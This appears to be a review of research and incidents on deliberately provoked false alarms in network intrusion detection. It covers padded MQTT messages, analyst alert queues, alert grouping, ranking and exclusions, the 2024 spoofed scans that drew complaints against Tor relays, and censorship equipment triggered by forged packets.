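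The loss of port scans looks less like chance, because it occurred in all three retrained versions of DCNNBiLSTM and all three of SF-CNN-LSTM, though in none of CNN-LSTM-GRU's. But Ahsan and Liu don't report retraining any detector on the original data alone, so the effect of retraining can't be separated from the effect of the padded messages. They also give DCNNBiLSTM's accuracy before retraining as 99.64% in one table and 95% in another, so it is unclear whether the "before" figures describe the same trained detector they attacked.

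Hybrid CNN-LSTM performed worst. Its accuracy fell to about 52% even with the smallest number of padded messages, which is probably lower than if it had labeled all traffic harmless. Ahsan and Liu suggest that its 18 features were too few. None of them were MQTT features, so it may have had no way to distinguish padded sensor messages from attacks of a similar length.

### Other defences

Most research on adversarial training for intrusion detectors concerns evasion, and its results may not apply to false-alarm attacks. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) reviews several such defences, including one for industrial networks that retrains detectors on a mixture of original and altered samples. Some of the samples it uses have lost the typical characteristics of an attack. If any of these have become harmless, labelling them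 as attacks could teach the detector to raise more false alarms.

*A Defensive Framework Against Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) warns that a detector trained on unrealistic altered samples may overfit to them and become worse at recognising normal traffic. Padding messages from a real connection avoids part of this problem, but a detector could still learn one style of padding and fail on another, as CNN-LSTM-GRU failed on new topics.

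Methods for reducing ordinary false alarms don't address deliberate ones. Ahmad and Ahmed designed theirs for an attacker who sends known kinds of malicious traffic and doesn't adapt to the detector. The work on vehicle networks doesn't provide a defence against deliberate false alarms either. Hossain and Moriano compared detectors without testing a defence, and Maverick's developers describe altering only attack frames.

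Simpler measures might work against padding in particular. The operator could block the padded topic names by listing exact topics instead of using a wildcard, and could limit message size to close to what the sensors normally send. If the traffic isn't encrypted, the detector's software could also remove trailing blanks before it measures a message. Ahsan and Liu tested none of these measures. An attacker could respond by varying the messages in another way or by padding with something other than blanks, though a size limit doesn't depend on what the padding contains.

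## What extra alarms do to the people who investigate them

Analysts can investigate only so many alerts in an hour, so time spent on false alarms delays their response to real attacks. Field studies show how many alerts analysts already face, but none separates the false alarms that attackers provoked from accidental ones. The evidence on deliberate false alarms comes from a simulation and calculations, and the results of both depend on how the security operations centre groups, ranks and discards its alerts.

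### An ordinary day's alerts

The most detailed count comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an Illinois research centre with a nine-person security team. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitoring tool raised between April 2018 and July 2022. The tool raised an average of about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. A new system dealt with 44.9% of the later alerts automatically, for instance by blocking the sender, which left about 13,800 a day for people. Spending 30 seconds on each would take 115 hours a day, so nine people could not have investigated every alert individually.

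Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause:

| Cause | Meaning | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | The attacker compromised a system or caused damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | The attacker tried and failed | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | The rule matched correctly, but the activity had a legitimate explanation | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
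| Unknown | The researchers could not establish the cause | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

Precision is about 0.01% if only successful attacks count as real, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. It also depends on whether alerts or break-ins are counted, because 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts for true attacks came from a single break-in.

In that break-in, in November 2021, an attacker took over a database server and used it to scan other networks. The first alert came at 3:44 a.m., within minutes of the compromise. By the time an analyst blocked the server at 7:11, it had set off 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine on that network in four hours. Even such a strong signal went unanswered for three and a half hours, perhaps because few people were on duty. The centre operates around the clock, but its staff discovered most attacks during working hours. An attacker who wanted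 false alarms to cause the longest delay would presumably send them at night.

Even with a shorter queue, analysts could not have used the network alerts to detect four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022.

Analysts distinguish benign triggers from false alarms. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate, and the researchers concluded that most such alarms were benign triggers. Another interviewee had a customer who sold "drop tables", apparently a kind of folding table. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a database command. The team couldn't switch the rule off without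 missing real attacks of that kind.

*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) examined about 30 million alerts that signature-based detectors raised over 390 days at two customers of a commercial security operations centre. The centre reported 42 incidents in that period, or about one for every 700,000 alerts. The alert total overstates the analysts' workload because it includes alerts from rules that the centre had switched off for them. A minority of rules raised most of the alerts.

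Estimates of how many alerts reach a person vary widely. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest at nearly 1,000, but also cites reports of well over 10,000. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found hundreds of high-priority alerts a day at a large internet company after filtering and merging, although its abstract says that thousands remain for manual triage. Some of these differences come from whether alerts are counted before or after software removes duplicates. Researchers have no standard workload to which they can add an attacker's false alarms.

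### Deliberate false alarms among ordinary ones

Yang and colleagues' categories don't record why someone sent the traffic. A packet with a copied attack pattern would look like a failed attack attempt. A padded sensor reading would be a false positive, not a benign trigger, but the study didn't count false positives separately, so any such readings would probably be among the alerts of unknown cause. The data therefore can't show whether any of the 115.6 million alerts came from a false-alarm attack.

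Ordinary false alarms are easier to manage because they tend to repeat and come from sources the team can identify. Yang and colleagues traced 2.7 million benign triggers to security tests by outside contractors and 2.6 million to failures in the logging system. Once analysts know a contractor's addresses, they can ignore alerts from those addresses. Identifying the sources still took a lot of manual work, partly because of poor records. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a test that a member of the security team had set up and not documented.

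When analysts learn to recognise a false alarm, an attacker can change its type, timing or apparent source. The attacker can also time false alarms to coincide with a real intrusion, which accidental ones do only by chance.

Extra alarms may also make analysts' decisions worse. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) proposes measuring alert fatigue by the false-positive rate, the share of alerts left undecided, and the decline in decision quality. None of the field studies compares these measures before and during a deliberate flood of alarms.

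People often cite the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target as an example of alert fatigue. A detection tool correctly flagged the malware, and Target's team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who didn't act on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the alarm. This is plausible, but the case doesn't establish that earlier false alarms were why they didn't act.

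### How long an alert waits

A simple queue shows why a few extra alarms can matter a lot to a busy team but very little to a less busy one. Suppose alerts arrive randomly, averaging λ an hour, and the team handles them one at a time in order of arrival, spending the same time on each. If the team can handle m alerts an hour, each takes 1/m hours. The load, r = λ/m, is the share of time the team is busy.

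A new alert waits for two things:

- The team may be working on another alert. The chance of this is r, and on average half of that alert's time remains, which adds r/(2m) to the expected wait.
- Other alerts may already be waiting. If the average wait is W, the average number waiting is λW, a relationship known as Little's law. Each takes 1/m hours, which adds λW/m, or rW.

So W = r/(2m) + rW, and solving for W gives

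W = r / (2m(1 − r))

The term 1 − r is the team's spare capacity, and the wait grows very quickly as it approaches zero. For a team that can handle 120 alerts an hour:

| Alerts per hour | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 75 seconds |
| 115 | 96% | 345 seconds |
| 118 | 98% | 885 seconds |
| 119 | 99% | 1,785 seconds |
| 140 | 117% | No stable average; the backlog grows by 20 an hour |

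If an attacker adds 18 false alarms an hour to the first team's usual 100 alerts, the average wait rises from just over a minute to nearly 15 minutes. Adding 40 an hour leaves a backlog of 160 alerts after an eight-hour shift, so an alert that arrives at the end of the shift waits 80 minutes.

The formula gives a long-run average. A queue that starts empty and runs close to capacity can take more than a day to approach it, so a short burst of false alarms does less damage than the table suggests. But if the burst exceeds the team's capacity, a backlog remains after it ends. A team that can handle 120 alerts an hour and receives 100 ordinary ones would need about eight hours to clear a backlog of 160 after the attack stopped.

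The result also depends on how long an investigation takes. An analyst can dismiss an obvious false alarm in 30 seconds, but in Li and colleagues' user study, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a high-severity alert. At 15 minutes each, 120 alerts an hour would require 30 analysts, and four convincing false alarms an hour would fully occupy one. A few plausible alarms may therefore take more of a team's time than hundreds of crude ones.

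### A simulated security operations centre

Ahsan and Liu used a similar queue to estimate the effect of their padded sensor messages. Their simulated team spends 30 seconds on each alert, so it can handle 120 an hour, and 115 to 119 arrive each hour. Genuine alerts arrive at random, while false ones arrive at regular intervals. They varied the share of false alerts from 0.8% to 16%, a range they derived by assuming that the attacker controls 1% to 20% of the devices, and ran each experiment ten times.

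The paper reports that false alarms increased the wait for genuine alerts from 56.37 to 154.32 seconds over one hour, and from 9.49 to 11.41 hours over one day. It calls these figures both "cumulative" and "average", which are very different measures. It also doesn't give the arrival rate for each figure, although the formula implies that going from 115 to 119 alerts an hour would by itself increase the long-run wait fivefold.

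The one-hour figures are plausible as averages per alert for a queue that starts empty. They would be far too small as totals, because 56 seconds divided among about 115 alerts is half a second each, which is too little for a team that is busy nearly all the time.

The one-day figures don't fit the described queue, whether they are average or total waits. An average wait of 9.49 hours would require more than 1,100 alerts in the queue, but fewer alerts arrive each day than the team can handle. If the figures are totals, the extra 1.92 hours is spread over roughly 2,800 alerts, or about 2.5 seconds per alert, which would hardly matter. Even the full 9.49 hours comes to only about 12 seconds per alert, while a new alert at this load should wait about 14 seconds on average just for the team to finish the one it is working on. The unit may be mislabelled, because an average of 9.49 to 11.41 minutes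 would be close to the formula's 9.75 minutes at 117 alerts an hour. But the paper uses hours throughout, so its claim of up to two hours' delay is unreliable.

A more basic problem is that the simulation holds the total number of alerts fixed, so the number of genuine alerts falls as the share of false ones rises. A real attacker adds false alarms to the existing workload, and the wait in the formula depends on the total. Replacing randomly timed alerts with regularly spaced ones should even shorten the queue slightly, because regular arrivals don't bunch together. It is therefore unclear why the simulated delay rose.

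The simulated analysts also never make mistakes, get tired or skip alerts. False alarms can only delay them, so the simulation can't show whether false alarms would lead someone to dismiss a real attack.

### Grouping related alerts

Ahsan and Liu applied their false-alarm percentage to the simulated team's 115 to 119 alerts an hour instead of to the network's traffic. With 1% of the 50,000 devices compromised, the team therefore receives less than one false alert an hour, whereas the detector would flag about 1.4 million messages.

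Software that groups related alerts could close most of that gap, but the outcome depends on the grouping rule. The following figures assume 500 compromised devices, 100 other alerts an hour, a capacity of 120, and a detector that labels all the altered messages as the same type of attack:

| Grouping rule | False alerts per hour | Effect on the queue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 million | The backlog grows by 1.4 million an hour |
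| One alert per device per hour | 500 | The backlog grows by 480 an hour |
| One alert per device per day, spread evenly | 21 | The backlog grows by about one an hour |
| One alert per attack type per hour | 1 | The average wait rises from 75 to 80 seconds |

The same attack could overwhelm the team or barely affect it, depending on the grouping rule. The induced false-alarm rate is about 80% in every row, so the rate alone isn't enough to predict the workload.

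An attacker can try to defeat alert grouping by varying whatever the software groups by. If it groups by source, the attacker can forge addresses to create more groups, at least where the network forwards the forged traffic. If it groups by attack type, the attacker can send traffic that matches many different signatures. Grouping by the targeted machine counters both tactics, but could put a real attack on that machine in the same group as the false alarms. An analyst who checks two or three alerts, finds them harmless and closes the group would then dismiss the real attack too.

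Grouping alerts also discards evidence. The monitoring tool that Yang and colleagues studied summarised a scan of many machines in a single alert, without listing the machines. The researchers could identify the victim in only 52% of alerts. By searching separate records of network connections, they increased the number of known victim addresses from about 18,000 to 69,000. The centre deletes those records after two years to save space, after which nobody can reconstruct what a summary left out.

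Better rules can reduce the number of alerts before they are grouped. Teuwen and colleagues found that rules caused significantly more unnecessary work if they had no limit on repeated alerts or did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Requiring evidence of success, such as a particular reply from the server, should also stop many copied patterns from raising alerts, because a server that doesn't run the vulnerable program won't give that reply. But the team would no longer see failed attempts, which can be an early warning.

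### Ranking alerts by risk

Analysts can start with the most suspicious alerts instead of working through them in order of arrival. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that scores each alert by its severity and by the pattern of alerts around it. For example, the score rises if the same machine sets off many alerts, or many types of alert, in a short time. Across eight datasets, the method ranked a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone.

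In one dataset with 44 real alerts and 9,142 false ones, the top 10% of the ranking contained 43 of the real alerts. Ranking by severity would have put about 29 there. This greatly reduces the work of checking ordinary false alarms, although seven of the eight datasets came from testbeds with simulated users.

An attacker can also aim for a high score, setting off unrelated high-risk alerts as a diversion. This can work better when alerts are ranked by risk, although Uetz and colleagues, who acknowledge the tactic, argue that it would work equally well without the ranking. In the same dataset, suppose the analysts have time for 919 alerts (10% of the total) and the attacker adds 1,000 false ones that all score above the real ones. Analysts who followed the ranking would find none of the 44 real alerts, while analysts who picked at random would find about four.

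High scores may be easy to forge, because tools that set off hundreds of different signatures at one machine produce the volume and variety of alerts that the method treats as risky. Yang and colleagues suggest also looking for rare combinations of alerts on one machine, because all three true attacks they tested had them, but the same tools could imitate those too. However, alerts that cluster on one machine are easy to review together, so an analyst might dismiss all 1,000 after examining a few. Uetz and colleagues didn't test ranking against deliberate false alarms, so it isn't known which effect would be larger.

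### Suppressing alerts

Suppression prevents alerts from reaching an analyst. One form is a rate limit, but a simple rate limit can discard a real alert that arrives during a flood. Tedesco and Aickelin therefore combined rate limiting with a map of how an intruder could move from one vulnerable machine to the next. Each step on the map has its own limit, so a flood of alerts about one step doesn't use up the allowance for another.

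They tried this on a recorded flood, with each limit set at two alerts a second plus a burst of 20. Alerts fell from 300,741 to 696. At 30 seconds each, one person would still need almost six hours to check them. The test measured the volume of alerts and the speed of the software, but not whether a real attack hidden in the flood would have remained visible. The flood also consisted of one kind of packet repeated, which is the easiest kind of flood to limit.

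An exclusion is a condition that analysts add to a rule so that it ignores a known source of false alarms. It can last for years, whereas a rate limit stops discarding alerts when the flood ends. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because people usually review a rule when it has raised an alert, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would have prompted a review.

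An exclusion hides a later attack if the attacker can meet its condition. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that a program without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of exclusions based on a file's location or name by choosing a suitable filename. The rules they studied mostly examine activity on computers rather than network traffic, and they come from a shared collection that doesn't include the changes organisations make locally.

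The same weakness could affect a network detector. Suppose a captured sensor causes so many false alarms that analysts exclude its address from the rule. The attacker can then use that sensor for a real attack without triggering the rule. This would be a lasting version of the conditioning that Patton and colleagues described, because the exclusion stays in place after a new analyst takes over. None of the studies documents an attacker deliberately provoking such an exclusion.

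Analysts could limit the damage by excluding only messages from that sensor that have the expected topic and a valid reading followed by nothing but blanks. An attempt to log in to another machine would then still raise an alert. They could also give every exclusion an expiry date to prompt a review, since the suppressed alerts no longer would, but the false alarms would return each time an exclusion expired.

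## Incidents in which forged traffic set off automatic responses

A few forged packets may be enough to do harm when a program acts on an alarm before anyone investigates it. In the best-documented case, in October and November 2024, someone sent packets that appeared to come from machines in the Tor network, which provoked complaints to the companies hosting those machines.

### The Tor complaints

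Tor hides who is communicating with whom by passing encrypted traffic through several volunteers' machines, called relays. Only the last relay, the exit, contacts the open internet. A few machines called directory authorities maintain the list of relays. According to *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the Tor Project's account of the incident, complaints that these authorities were scanning other networks began on 20 October. The attacker mainly impersonated non-exit relays, which have no reason to contact machines outside Tor.

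The attack had four steps:

1. From a network that let forged source addresses out, the attacker sent TCP connection requests to many machines around the world, using relays' addresses as the source. The requests went to port 22, which machines normally use for Secure Shell (SSH), a protocol for logging in remotely.
2. Sensors on some of the receiving networks logged the relays as scanners.
3. Some of those networks automatically sent a complaint to the company that hosted the relay, with an extract from the log as evidence.
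4. The hosting company forwarded the complaint to the relay's operator, and in some cases took the relay offline.

The requests contained no exploit or malware, and the machines that received them came to no harm.

Pierre Bourdon, a software engineer who blogs as delroth, received one of these complaints in the early hours of 29 October. Its log listed 25 refused connections to port 22 over 73 minutes. Bourdon spent an hour or two looking for malware on the server and found none. The server's traffic also looked normal from outside the virtual machine, where malware couldn't have hidden any of it.

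Bourdon then noticed packets arriving from port 22 on machines that the server had never contacted. They were TCP resets, which a machine sends to refuse or abandon a connection. Because replies to a spoofed request go to the impersonated machine, the resets suggested that someone was forging the server's address. Such stray replies are called backscatter. Bourdon also found backscatter on relays in other countries with different internet providers, so a fault at one hosting company couldn't explain it.

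In *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?*, Bourdon asked other operators whether they had noticed the same thing. One operator had 11 addresses at the hosting company Hetzner and had received complaints about only the three that ran relays. Another blocked all traffic to the complaining network on 30 October, then received a complaint about packets from 3 November. Assuming the block worked, those packets couldn't have come from the relay. Such a block only helps the operator prove innocence. It can't stop the attack because, as Palmer (2024) pointed out in the same discussion, the forged packets never pass through the relay.

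### Connection requests or password guesses?

Reports differed on what the attacker sent. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024) described failed SSH logins from a brute-force attack, in which someone tries many passwords, but the technical evidence suggests the attacker sent only connection requests.

To try a password, a client must complete the TCP handshake and agree on encryption with the server. The attacker couldn't normally do either without seeing the server's replies. Bourdon's log recorded refused connections, not failed logins, and an operator in Bourdon's thread described a complaint based on three connection requests. Andrew Morris, founder of GreyNoise, a company that maps internet traffic, also called the packets connection requests in a message reproduced in *Someone is attacking Tor right now*. Refused connections to a login port are easy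 to mistake for failed logins, which may explain why the other version reports failed logins.

The same operator also reported a complaint about what looked like forged attempts to probe a website for vulnerabilities. Such probes would have had to send data as well as a connection request, but the message included no log, so it is unclear what traffic the sensor received.

### How the hosting companies responded

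Investigators found the source of the forged packets and shut it down on 7 November, as gus (2024), in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, announced that day. By then, operators had received very different treatment from their hosting companies for much the same complaints:

| Hosting company | What operators reported |
|---|---|
| Hetzner | Forwarded complaints, and told Bourdon that it doesn't usually act on this kind |
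| OVH | Forwarded complaints and left the relays running |
| Vultr | Opened four tickets about one relay and closed them without further action |
| Ionos | Locked the account of an operator who lost about ten servers |
| Dataclub | Shut down a relay without warning |
| An unnamed data centre | Disconnected a server's power and at first refused to reconnect it; the relay was offline for about 72 hours |

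The complaints may not have been the only cause of the Ionos case. The operator later suggested that having 13 of the company's cheapest servers might itself have looked like abuse.

The Tor Project concluded that the attack temporarily took a few relays offline and had no effect on users. OCCRP's *Unknown Hackers Attacked the Darknet During U.S. Election* (2024) quotes a more specific estimate from the project, between 50 and 150 relays out of thousands. Losing that many relays is compatible with no effect on users, since Tor can route traffic through others. However, OCCRP also reported that some users lost access. Neither OCCRP nor the Tor Project's statement gave measurements, so the project's assessment is plausible but hard to check.

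The forged traffic mostly harmed relay operators, who had to search for malware, answer complaints and replace servers, even if users noticed nothing. Some hosting companies also blocked the directory authorities' addresses, which could remove a relay from Tor's list even if nobody had complained about that relay.

The effects continued after the source was shut down. One operator observed forged packets until 9 November and received a complaint dated 12 November. Another lost a relay after the announcement. Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's founders, had warned that hosting companies would still be working through old complaints for some days, but the later packets suggest that some forging also continued.

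Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Someone claimed responsibility on a blog and said the aim was to punish people who distribute child sexual abuse material, but Morris doubted this. He guessed that someone wanted Tor to be unusable around the US election, but Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at University College London, saw no significant motive for that.

Many complaints came from one company, WatchDogCyberDefense. According to SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network*, the company later began working on a way to identify forged addresses. When an operator explained the forgery to another security company, that company cited the address's record on VirusTotal, a site that collects security companies' verdicts, as proof of infection. If earlier false reports had contributed to that record, the company was treating a result of the attack as independent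 evidence of infection.

### Banks on a blocklist

A similar attack in April 2019 affected blocklists, the lists of addresses that firewalls and other security products block. Someone sent scans across the internet with forged addresses belonging to Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, SunTrust and other US banks. CyberScoop's *Someone is spoofing big bank IP addresses* reported that the traffic began on a Friday and was continuing the following Tuesday evening. There was too little of it to overwhelm anyone's network. Morris, whose company had noticed the traffic, suggested that the attacker wanted to trick security products into blocking the banks and embarrass the products' makers.

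Forged traffic caused at least one product to block legitimate addresses. ThreatSTOP, a company that supplies blocklists, reports in *Bank IP Address Spoofing* that one of its sources listed every address that appeared to send a packet to that source's honeypots, machines that exist only to attract unsolicited traffic. The source didn't check whether the sender completed a handshake, so forged packets could put legitimate addresses on the list. ThreatSTOP's customers experienced false positives until the company removed that source from its main lists and exempted more addresses known to be legitimate. The company says it did this quickly, but doesn't say how long the blocks lasted or how many customers they affected.

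The customers risked losing access to their banks' services, and the banks had to contact each security company separately to get the blocks removed. Nobody measured how many legitimate connections failed, so the case shows that automatic blocking was vulnerable but provides little evidence about the damage.

ThreatSTOP describes another way to get an innocent address blocked, which needs no forged packets. The owner of a known malicious domain name can point it at an innocent machine's address. A blocklist that automatically adds whatever address the domain points to will then list that machine.

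China's national censorship system, the Great Firewall, had a similar weakness in 2014. It copied addresses from a list of servers published by VPN Gate, a service for getting around censorship, and blocked them without checking that they belonged to VPN Gate servers. *Your Censor is My Censor* (Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) recounts how VPN Gate's developers added innocent addresses to the list. For two days, they could choose which addresses the firewall blocked. It then began checking addresses before blocking them.

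### Censorship equipment turned against its users

Bock and colleagues showed that forged traffic could have the same effect, and measured how reliably it worked. Censorship equipment works much like a signature-based intrusion detector with an automatic response. It looks for forbidden words or website names and cuts off any connection that contains one. In some countries it also blocks later traffic between the same two machines for a minute or more, even if that traffic is harmless. Bock and colleagues call this residual censorship.

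An attacker can make a country's censorship equipment block a victim's traffic to a server by sending that server a forbidden request with the victim's address as the source. The request carries no harmful payload, and the attacker doesn't need to be in that country.

Bock and colleagues tested this on their own machines. They used a university service that sends forged packets only to recipients that have agreed to receive them. The servers were in China, Iran and Kazakhstan, and the 17 victim machines were spread around the world. They repeated each attack 20 times:

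| Country | Type of forged request | Length of block | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Unencrypted or encrypted web request | Usually 180 seconds | 100% for every victim |
| Kazakhstan | Encrypted web request | 120 seconds | 100% for every victim |
| Kazakhstan | Unencrypted web request | 120 seconds | 100% for eight victims, 0% for the other eight |
| China | Unencrypted web request | About 90 seconds | 0% to 100%, depending on the victim and server |

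The forged packets and the victim's packets usually had to pass through the same equipment, which probably explains the failures in Kazakhstan. Whenever the attack failed there, the two routes joined only after passing the censor. Even so, encrypted requests worked against the same victims, and Bock and colleagues couldn't explain why.

The blocks in Iran and Kazakhstan applied only to traffic from one port on the victim's machine. In the experiment, the attacker knew which port the victim would use. A real attacker normally wouldn't, and would have to trigger a block for each of the 65,535 possible ports. With two packets per port, renewed every 120 seconds in Kazakhstan, that comes to

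2 × 65,535 / 120 ≈ 1,092 packets per second

or about 0.6 megabits per second, which an ordinary internet connection can handle. But this is a calculation. The 100% success rates come from the easier test, so they don't show how reliably an attacker could block all the ports at once.

In both countries, any matching packet from the victim restarts the timer, so a program that keeps trying to reconnect prolongs its own block. Bock and colleagues advise victims to stop sending for a few minutes. Victims usually can't tell what caused the block, because the equipment doesn't report why the connection failed.

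One forged packet is enough to trigger a newer part of the Great Firewall, which began blocking certain websites over QUIC in April 2024. QUIC is a protocol for web traffic that runs over UDP, so it doesn't use TCP's handshake. Zohaib, Zao and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, found that one request for a forbidden site made the firewall drop all UDP traffic from the sender to the same port on that server for 180 seconds.

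The researchers tested the attack on 32 of their own cloud machines, each in a different region outside China. For 30 minutes, one machine in the US sent forged requests to a server in Guangzhou every second, while each of the 32 machines tried to reach the server every five seconds. Only 3% to 7% of requests from 17 of the machines got through. Another seven machines lost between about a third and two-thirds of their requests. The other eight lost none, probably because their packets took a different route from the forged ones.

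Zohaib and colleagues attribute most of the requests that got through from the 17 machines to brief gaps when a block expired. There should have been about ten such gaps, and if each lasted a second or two, together they would account for only two to four requests per machine. Between 10 and 26 got through, so the firewall probably also missed some of the forged packets or took longer to act on them.

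Zohaib and colleagues warned that an attacker could use the method to cut China off from foreign domain-name servers, causing widespread outages. They reported it to China's national computer emergency team in early 2025 and got no reply. The firewall later stopped reacting to QUIC requests from outside the country, but the researchers say the attack still works from inside.

### Filtering forged addresses

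These cases show that an attacker can set off an automatic response without a harmful payload, but they don't show that small changes to harmless traffic can make a learned detector do the same. The known triggers were a connection request, a forbidden name and an entry on a list. Except in the VPN Gate and domain-name tricks, the attacker also had to forge a source address, so the most direct remedy is to stop forged packets from reaching the internet.

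An internet provider knows which addresses it has assigned to each customer, so it can discard packets that claim to come from any other address. Guidance known as BCP 38 has recommended this since 1998. The check works best close to the sender. Bourdon explains that a large carrier passes on traffic from so many other networks that it can't tell which source addresses to expect.

An attacker needs only one network that lets forged packets out. Networks have little reason to hurry to add filtering, because they pay for it and it mostly protects other people. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, asks volunteers to run software that tests whether forged packets can leave their network. Its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025) listed a North American network that had first let such packets out in September 2016 and was still doing so nine years later. The *Spoofer Report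 for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) listed that network among those that had fixed the problem. The project can only test networks where someone runs its software, so it can't show how many others remain open.

### Waiting for a completed handshake

The receiving network can protect itself even if other networks don't filter forged traffic. It can wait for a completed handshake before raising an alarm, as Snort's connection tracking does. Active Countermeasures' *TOR Network DOS Attack* explains that an impersonated machine sends a reset instead of completing the handshake, because it never asked for a connection. An impersonated machine behind a firewall may send nothing.

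This check would have prevented most of the false reports about Tor relays, but a sensor can perform it only by answering the connection request. The logs in the complaints recorded refused connections, so the complaining network could not check whether the sender was real. Blocklist maintainers may have even less information, since some receive only addresses from their sources, without the packets. Matching requests to replies on a busy link also takes a lot of memory and processing.

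Because the check ignores incomplete connections, a blocklist that used it would miss many real scanners. They learn whether a port is open from the first reply and move on without completing the handshake.

Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how common forged requests are, which varies. Rapid7's *The Masked SYNger* (2020) described a record number of apparently forged senders whose scans never completed a handshake. APNIC's *Decoding TCP SYN for stronger network security* (2025), however, found no evidence of forged addresses among the connection requests in its honeypot data, although its author had expected some. A blocklist maintainer could therefore see no problem for a long time, then list thousands of innocent machines in a few days. As a compromise, the maintainer could record incomplete connections for analysts but block an address automatically only after it has completed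 a handshake.

Censors would find the check harder to apply because traffic in each direction may take a different route, so the equipment that receives the client's packets may never receive the server's reply. Bock and colleagues instead recommend that equipment drop only packets whose sequence numbers fit the forbidden connection, which would not affect the victim's other connections. QUIC is harder still to handle because, as Zohaib and colleagues point out, an attacker could forge both sides of the exchange.

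Hosting companies can also check whether the packets in a complaint ever left their network. Complete traffic records settle the question, but many large networks record only a sample of their packets. A sample could easily miss the three requests in one of the Tor complaints even if the relay had sent them. A company with only sampled records could ask the customer for an explanation before disconnecting anything.

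During the Tor attack, Morris advised hosting companies to ignore complaints about port 22 traffic from a list of affected addresses, and CyberInsider's *Tor Relays Targeted in IP Spoofing Campaign Causing Widespread Disruptions* reported similar advice from Tor. Ignoring these complaints protects innocent relays, but if an attacker later took over one of them and used it for real scanning, the hosting company would ignore complaints about that too. Ending the exemption when the forged traffic stopped would reduce that risk.

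Neither address filtering nor a handshake check would stop an attacker who uses a captured sensor, as in Ahsan and Liu's experiment. An automatic response would then block the machine that actually sent the traffic, but because of a false alarm.

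## Automatic response in vehicles, industrial plants and security centres

The damage a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers and how quickly someone can undo it. The table lists the main responses from least to most damaging. "Observed" means it happened in an incident or in ordinary operation, "tested" means researchers produced it in an experiment, and "argued" means it rests on reasoning alone.

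| Response | What a false alarm would do | How to undo it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Use storage and add to the analysts' queue | Close the alert | Observed for accidental false alarms, argued for deliberate ones |
| Limit a machine's traffic | Delay or drop some of its messages | Lift the limit | Argued |
| Block an address | Cut off a legitimate user or service | Remove the block from every list that copied it | Observed with the US banks, tested on censorship equipment |
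| Isolate a machine | Stop everything it does for other machines | Reconnect it and restart whatever depended on it | Observed with Tor relays, though a person may have made the final decision |
| Stop a physical process | Halt production, or disable part of a vehicle | Inspect the equipment and restart it | Argued |

The ranking of responses by harm can change with the target. Blocking the address of a company's only domain-name server would do more harm than isolating one laptop. Even a traffic limit can do harm, because a controller that needs a reading every second may act on an old value if only one in ten gets through.

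*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) also describes systems that, instead of blocking a whole message, remove the suspicious part and deliver the rest, for example by stripping an infected attachment from an email. Such a system would remove the blanks from a padded sensor message and deliver the temperature, so a false alarm would do almost no harm. This works only if the software can identify the suspicious part and the receiver doesn't need that part.

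### What a car does after an alert

The main international rules are in the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which sets the cybersecurity requirements for approving a new type of vehicle in the countries that apply it. Manufacturers must equip vehicles to detect and prevent attacks, support monitoring, and keep data for later investigation. They must also keep monitoring vehicles after registration and deal "within a reasonable timeframe" with threats that need a response.

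Under these requirements, a car doesn't have to brake, disconnect a control unit or warn the driver. "Prevent" could cover a firewall that drops a message, so the regulation allows automatic responses without prescribing one.

More detail comes from AUTOSAR, a partnership of car manufacturers and suppliers that publishes standards for vehicle software. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Intrusion Detection System* (2025) sets out how a security event travels through the car:

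1. Software in a control unit notices something suspicious and reports it to a program called the intrusion detection system manager.
2. The manager applies filters to decide whether the event is worth keeping.
3. Events that pass go into a protected memory, to a reporting unit elsewhere in the car, or to both.
4. The reporting unit can forward them to a security operations centre if the manufacturer wants this.

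The standard's nine use cases cover collecting, filtering, storing, forwarding and protecting events and the manager's settings, but none covers a reaction by the car.

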